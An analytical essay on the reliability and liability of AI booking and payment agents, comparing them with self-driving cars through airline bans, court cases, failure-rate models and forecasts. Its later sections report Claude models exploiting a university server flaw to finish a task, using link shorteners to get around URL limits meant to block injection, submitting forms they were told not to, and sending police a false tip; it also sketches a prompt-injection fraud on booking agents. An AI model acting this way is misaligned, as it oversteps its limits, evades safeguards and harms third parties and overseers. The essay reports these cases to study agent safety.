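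Critics see a commercial motive, and United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has been open about it. "I don't want to create another middleman," he told an audience in Chicago, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that airlines already have to deal with Google, price-comparison sites and online agencies, and that automated searches cost them money. Airlines also lose chances to sell better seats when an agent handles the checkout. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry that AI companies could eventually want payment for bookings, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*. Others accuse United of a double standard because it uses AI for some of its own customer service.

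United's stated reasons are sound, but they don't explain the whole ban. The rule about explosives applies to check-in, not to buying a ticket. If an agent books through a travel agency with a token and never logs in to the customer's account, the customer doesn't need to share a password. United's terms let it grant permission, so it could approve such agents later.

Customers can also lose a flight because of the ban. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that the contract lets United cancel an agent's booking without notice, even if the agent bought exactly what the customer wanted. Bookings made before 11 November are not affected. According to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*, the airline may also take miles from people who use prohibited booking practices, and it hasn't explained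 how it will detect agents that book through other companies. The Tribune's *United Airlines tightens controls on third-party AI agents over data, safety risks* adds that United plans to tell customers how to get help if an agent does something they didn't intend.

Southwest Airlines, by contrast, launched a plugin on 6 October that lets people search and compare its flights inside ChatGPT. They still buy their tickets on Southwest's website, so the two airlines disagree more about who may search than about who should make the purchase. Delta supports some assistants that can prove their identity. American says some AI tools can already help people buy tickets, but it monitors automated traffic and may block it.

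### How few people let an agent buy

Outside agents still place very few orders. In the week of Halloween 2026, Uber handled about 320 million rides and deliveries. Agents booked four of the rides and placed 500 of the food orders, which together made up about one in 635,000 transactions. etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026) reports that DoorDash has received only a few hundred orders from agents.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, pointed out that booking a ride in the app takes 50 seconds on average and reordering a favourite meal takes 90, which leaves little time for an agent to save. Choosing a flight takes longer, but agents can be slow too. When AFAR's reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún, it took 21 minutes to find one for $767. Google's ordinary AI search found a flight $138 cheaper in under ten seconds, and Meta's Muse found the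 same fare in three minutes. Both Gemini and Muse prompted for confirmation before booking.

Travellers seem more willing to let AI search for flights than buy them. Nearly half of the air passengers in a 2026 survey by the International Air Transport Association had used AI to help plan trips and find flights. But in a survey by the travel research company Skift, only 2% of leisure travellers were willing to let an agent book a ticket on its own. That could change quickly, as Muse has more than 10 million users and Harteveldt expects booking flights with AI to be common within three years.

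There have been too few orders to judge safety well yet. Even if all 504 of Uber's agent transactions had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The airlines' own systems reach far more people, and they haven't had to wait for customers to trust an outside agent with a credit card. American's has been moving passengers for three summers, and Delta planned to offer its assistant to every user of its app.

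### Who pays for the mistake

The law is clearest when the mistake comes from the company's own assistant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket after his grandmother's death and claim the cheaper bereavement fare later. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which it called "remarkable", and the claim that Moffatt should have checked the answer against another page of the website.

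The reasoning would seem to cover Delta's assistant, which told a customer something false about her own booking. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and the chatbot in that case only gave information. In the United States, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 blocks many claims against airlines under state law. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the act bars claims under state consumer-protection statutes but permits some claims for breach of contract. McCarthy would therefore probably have to argue that Delta broke its agreement with her by cancelling a flight she had asked to keep.

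When customers use their own agent, they usually bear the loss at first. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which says that software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, but only if the system gave them no chance to correct the error, and most checkouts provide that chance on an order review page. It is also unclear whether an agent's mistake counts as the customer's.

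Heyneman's case is harder because his agent negotiated with a person and went against its instructions. Had a human assistant done the same, Heyneman could still have owed the money if his own conduct had given the businessman good reason to believe the assistant had authority. Courts have little experience applying that rule to software, and Heyneman's dispute ended without a ruling. Shem Malmquist, an aviation safety expert, told The Epoch Times that passengers could plausibly deny authorising an agent's actions in a booking, which leaves it unclear who is responsible. He considers United's ban reasonable while the industry works this out.

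Companies are settling the question of who is responsible for an agent's actions in their own favour. Delta says passengers are responsible for whatever an assistant books. United's terms treat both the person who runs an agent and the person it acts for as having accepted the airline's conditions. When Amazon blocked Muse in September, it relied on terms that bind the shopper, not Meta.

A credit card offers less protection than people may expect. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase counts as unauthorised only if the buyer had no actual or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Fowler had logged Operator in to his account himself, and he received the eggs. Debit card rules are stricter in one respect, because they generally exclude payments by anyone the customer gave access to. Mastercard's record of approval could settle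 some of these disputes, but not always in the customer's favour, since it would prove that a traveller had agreed to Lansing as well as that an agent had charged too much.

Customers could try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites an insurance industry report which found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. For an agent that costs $200 a month, as Operator did, the cap would be $2,400, which is less than a tenth of the Davos sponsorship.

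Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity over purchases made by Perplexity's Comet browser agent. The case may clarify when an agent is allowed to shop on a site whose owner objects, but it is less likely to settle who reimburses a customer when an agent buys the wrong thing. The European Union's new product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, make developers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, such as the price of a ticket to the wrong city.

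## Whether the argument from driving applies to booking and payment agents

A wrong flight booking rarely hurts anyone, so a booking agent can presumably fail far more often than a driverless car and still be worth using. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm the failures do, how soon someone notices them, and whether anyone can undo them. People who have compared the two technologies disagree about how harmful agents' failures are and how agents will learn to handle rare cases.

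### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, compared self-driving cars with AI agents in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Around 2014, an early Waymo drove him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the product was very close. He explains the long wait that followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

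Karpathy thinks failures in serious software, like failures in driving, can do serious harm. A mistake in a company's code could leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people, and he sees almost no limit to how bad such failures could get. He makes an exception for casual programming, where little depends on the result.

His rule that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is a rough impression from one project, and it is too optimistic if rare situations have a heavy tail. Even if the rule holds, demonstrating each extra nine takes ten times as many trials as demonstrating the previous one, by the formula that RAND used for cars.

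### Patel's objections

Patel put two common objections to him. The first is that self-driving took so long because its mistakes are so serious, which suggests that agents whose mistakes are less serious could arrive sooner. The second is that driving projects spent much of their time building reliable perception and enough common sense to handle situations such as a person waving cars down the road. Today's language and vision models already have much of this. Moving an agent into a new kind of work might then be like moving a current driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

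Karpathy doubted that models gain so much without extra work, because they still make mistakes and have gaps in what they can do, but he agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade was far too long an estimate for useful agents to arrive, because new abilities tend to come quickly once the groundwork exists.

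### Narayanan and Cotra on learning from real use

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor compared driving with chess in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that booking travel is far less consequential than driving, but argue that its mistakes are still too costly for agents to learn by making them with real customers.

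Narayanan defended this "speed limit" the same month against Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In their published debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argued that the consequences of errors explain much of where agents already work. He found tools that research a question and write a report more useful than shopping agents, which take costly actions in the real world.

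Cotra thought companies might get around the limit by training agents on games, code and simulated tasks. As an illustration, she suggested that 10 million practice runs on video games might reduce the real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. She also suspected that agents were unreliable mainly because they were bad at noticing and correcting their own errors. If they became as good as humans at this, developers might not have to collect huge amounts of data to add each nine of reliability.

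The two agreed on what would count as evidence. Narayanan said he would substantially change his view if, in 2025 or 2026, a general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that he wanted to use it. Even a slow and expensive agent would convince him if it were reliable, because he expected costs to fall.

### A tolerable failure rate

A simple model shows how much the cost of errors matters. If a failure costs *L*, and the user will accept an average loss of *c* each time they use the system, the highest tolerable failure rate is

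*F* = *c* / *L*

If a failure by the agent loses a $500 ticket, a traveller who would accept an average loss of $1 per booking can tolerate one failure in 500 bookings.

For driving, *L* can be the amount the US government uses when it weighs the cost of preventing deaths. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure is meant for small changes in risk spread over many people, not for valuing a particular person's life. Someone who accepts an average loss of 10 cents a mile can therefore tolerate about seven deaths per billion miles. Human drivers had 11 per billion in 2025, so this standard requires a self-driving car to have a death rate about 36% lower.

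A ten-mile drive at 10 cents a mile has the same $1 allowance as the booking.

| | Booking a flight | Ten-mile drive |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted average loss | $1 | $1 |
| Cost of a failure | $500 | $14.2 million |
| Tolerable failure rate | 1 in 500 | 1 in 14.2 million |
| Nines needed | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Trials without a failure to show it, at 95% confidence | 1,500 bookings | 42.5 million drives |

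If Karpathy is right that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, the booking agent needs a little over a third as much work as the car. It still needs to be more reliable than agents have been shown to be. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% on simulated airline tasks, which means it failed about one in 20. That is about 25 times the tolerable rate, though not every failed task would cost someone a ticket.

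### Losses larger than the ticket

The model assumes that every failure costs the same, but a loss can be far larger than the price of a plane ticket, as with the agent that agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship in Davos. Suppose every failure costs at least $500, and the chance that it costs more than *x* dollars is (500/*x*)^1.1. Half of all failures then cost less than about $940, but the average is $5,500 because a few cost far more. The tolerable failure rate therefore falls from one in 500 to one in 5,500. If the exponent were 1 or less, the average would be infinite and no failure rate above zero would be low enough.

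Capping the loss at $5,000 would affect only 8% of these failures but reduce the average loss to about $1,500. That helps as much as preventing nearly three quarters of the failures. The numbers are invented, but when losses have a heavy tail, limiting what an agent can spend or access may do more good than a large improvement in its accuracy.

An agent's effects can extend well beyond its task. Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during internal tests and use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and used the flaw to finish the calculation.

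In another test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page. A shopping agent could make the same mistake on a site where one click completes a purchase.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, so the report isn't evidence of enormous losses. But an agent that can run commands on someone else's server could do damage unrelated to the price of what its user asked for.

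### Shared faults and fraud

Suppose a million people use the same agent to book a $500 flight every week. If each booking has an independent 1 in 500 chance of failing, about 2,000 fail each week, which costs $1 million. If a shared fault instead ruins every booking in one week out of 500, the average weekly loss is the same, but the bad week costs $500 million. A company that could refund 2,000 customers out of its ordinary revenue might go bankrupt refunding a million. There might also be too few seats left to rebook them.

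Shared software probably also explains why Waymo's incursions into work zones came in clusters. Waymo releases new versions in stages, but that would help only with faults common enough to show up early.

The model also fails when there is fraud, because a fraudster can make a rare input common. Suppose a fake hotel page with hidden instructions tricks an agent into paying $500 once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs the fraudster one cent. The fraudster earns an average of 50 cents per attempt, so an agent that resists 99.9% of the time is still a very profitable target. The attack loses money only if it works less than once in 50,000 attempts. A test on ordinary bookings would probably never include the fake page.

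Hidden instructions of this kind are called prompt injection, and Narayanan lists them among the barriers to useful agents. Driverless cars face a milder version of the problem when people put traffic cones on Waymos. Unlike someone placing a cone, who has to be near the car, a fraudster can try the same page on agents everywhere.

According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will open, partly to block injection attacks. Several of the Claude models in Anthropic's report used free link-shortening services to get around this limit while trying to finish their tasks.

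### Harm to other people, and late discovery

A user who decides what loss to accept has little reason to count other people's losses. If an agent reserves four refundable flights and cancels three the night before, its user loses nothing, but the airline may fly with empty seats.

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had given it example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, with instructions that barred it from logging in but not from submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. If detectives had believed it, they could have wasted time or suspected an innocent person, and the person running the agent would have suffered neither harm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that companies should be liable for what their agents do, which would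 give developers a reason to take such harms into account.

Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after Claude sent it, a delay the police department called "unacceptable". The company had also been late to find the incidents it disclosed earlier, in July, which dated back to April and which it found only through a review that began on 23 July.

Whether a mistake in an ordinary booking costs anything can depend on when the customer notices it. Suppose the airline gives a full refund within 24 hours. If customers notice 90% of wrong bookings in that time, the average failure costs $50 instead of $500, and the tolerable failure rate rises to one in 50. If they notice only half, the tolerable rate is one in 250. Travellers have more reason to check a card statement than Anthropic had to look for a stray police tip, but someone with a ticket for the wrong date may not notice until they reach the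 airport.

### What an agent can do that a moving car cannot

A car that stops in traffic creates a new danger, but an agent can usually delay buying a flight while it checks the details, though the fare may rise. Patel notes that a car's software has to respond quickly, which limits the size of its model. A booking agent could spend several minutes checking one purchase with the largest model available.

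Other software can also stop an agent before it acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. A car, however, can keep moving while its software waits, as Uber's car in Tempe did when it approached the pedestrian.

Anthropic tested its new detection tools on the reported incidents before publishing the October report, and the tools blocked all of them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew what those incidents looked like.

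An agent can also rehearse a booking on a copy of the website and check the result before using the real site. The rehearsal has to be technically separate from the real site. An unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form, either because its practice copy failed to load or because the model had closed the copy by accident.

Agents can reverse some mistakes, for example by cancelling a booking within the refund period. They can also ask the user before acting, which is worthwhile when

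*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the agent is about to make a mistake, *d* is the chance that the user would catch it, and *k* is the cost of interrupting the user. If an interruption costs 50 cents' worth of someone's time and the user catches 80% of mistakes, the agent should ask about a $500 ticket whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 800. For a $20 grocery order, the threshold is one in 32.

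Asking too often can cancel out the benefit of an agent. If the agent asked at each of 30 steps, the interruptions would cost the user $15, and many people would rather book the flight themselves. Asking once, just before payment, costs 50 cents and still lets the user prevent the loss.

An agent can limit its questions to the cases that matter only if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Most models in the Princeton reliability study could not do this on airline tasks.

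Users may also stop reading the questions carefully. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, quotes a 2026 interview in which Karpathy said he couldn't remember when he had last corrected his coding agent and had come to trust it more and more. If a traveller's chance of catching a mistake falls from 80% to 10%, nine out of ten wrong tickets will get through even if the agent asks about every one. Tesla drivers face the same problem, although a traveller has time to read the screen.

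### The forecasts against the evidence of 2026

Agents improved at programming much faster than Karpathy had expected. In October 2025 he predicted that it would take about a decade for agents to work like a hired employee or intern. By February 2026 he had concluded that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents do 80% of it in December. He warned that the agents still made subtle conceptual mistakes and worked from wrong assumptions.

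Cotra, who now works at the evaluation organisation METR, also had to revise her forecast. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year, agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) raised that to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. *The twilight of the chatbots*, published by One Useful Thing, describes a later test in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and built software that would have taken human engineers two to 17 weeks.

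These results are strong evidence against a ten-year wait for useful coding agents, but weaker evidence about nines of reliability. Cotra's forecasts concern how long a task an agent can complete half the time, and a booking agent that succeeded half the time would be useless. Of the 19 longest tasks in METR's collection, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Programmers can often tolerate that because they can run tests and discard a bad attempt before anyone uses it. Fast progress in programming therefore fits Narayanan's argument that agents succeed first where errors do little harm.

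Karpathy's rule could still hold, since it is about how much work each nine of reliability takes, not how long it takes. If agents do more of that work themselves, each nine may take less time than it did at Tesla.

Patel's objection about general understanding has held up fairly well. General-purpose models given an airline's written policy now complete most simulated bookings, without the years of specialised development that self-driving cars needed. In June 2026, Patel tried to explain in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why agents were still improving more slowly at using websites than at programming. A thousand agents can practise the same coding task on identical copies of a program, but Amazon would block them if they all practised the same checkout. Companies can build copies of websites for practice, but this currently takes a lot of labour. Patel expects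 rapid progress once coding agents can build accurate copies themselves.

His explanation supports Narayanan's view of the present, because the outside world does limit agents' practice. It also supports Cotra's view of the future, because simulation may remove much of that limit. But simulation may not help with situations that nobody thinks to include in it, such as an airline's unusual rule for reissuing half of a return ticket.

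Patel's broader views have changed more than his view of this problem. In December 2025 he noted that companies were training web-browsing skills into models in advance, and took this as a sign that models couldn't yet learn on the job (Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, though earlier that year he had thought it was most of a decade away (Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Later that month he still maintained that models are less productive in ordinary office jobs because they lack certain learning abilities (Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes a similar weakness, that agents struggle to learn from rare events in their work. If someone notices the failures, the agents' developers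 can still collect them and retrain every copy, as car companies do.

Narayanan has kept his main position. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he defended his framework "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example because AI systems begin rapidly improving themselves. He also told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that AI's effects on the economy would take decades. His test, a flight-booking assistant that he would want to use, is closer to being met than in 2025 because some assistants can now book real flights. Few people let them do so, though this may be partly because of airline bans and the speed of ordinary apps.

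The rise in airline test scores supports Cotra's view. Agents improved greatly while placing very few real orders, so most of what they learned must have come from other kinds of training. But the tests were also simulations, so they can't show how well that learning carries over to real customers and websites. Wiblin (2026) calls the gap between clean tasks and messy real work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting advanced AI.

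Anthropic's report also complicates Cotra's hope that agents will become reliable by correcting their own errors. On the university's server, Claude noticed something had gone wrong, found another way and got its result. A test that checked only the result would have counted this as a success. The Tribune reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions. A booking agent has to learn when to give up as well as how to recover. When a payment is refused, it should tell the customer instead of looking for another way to pay.
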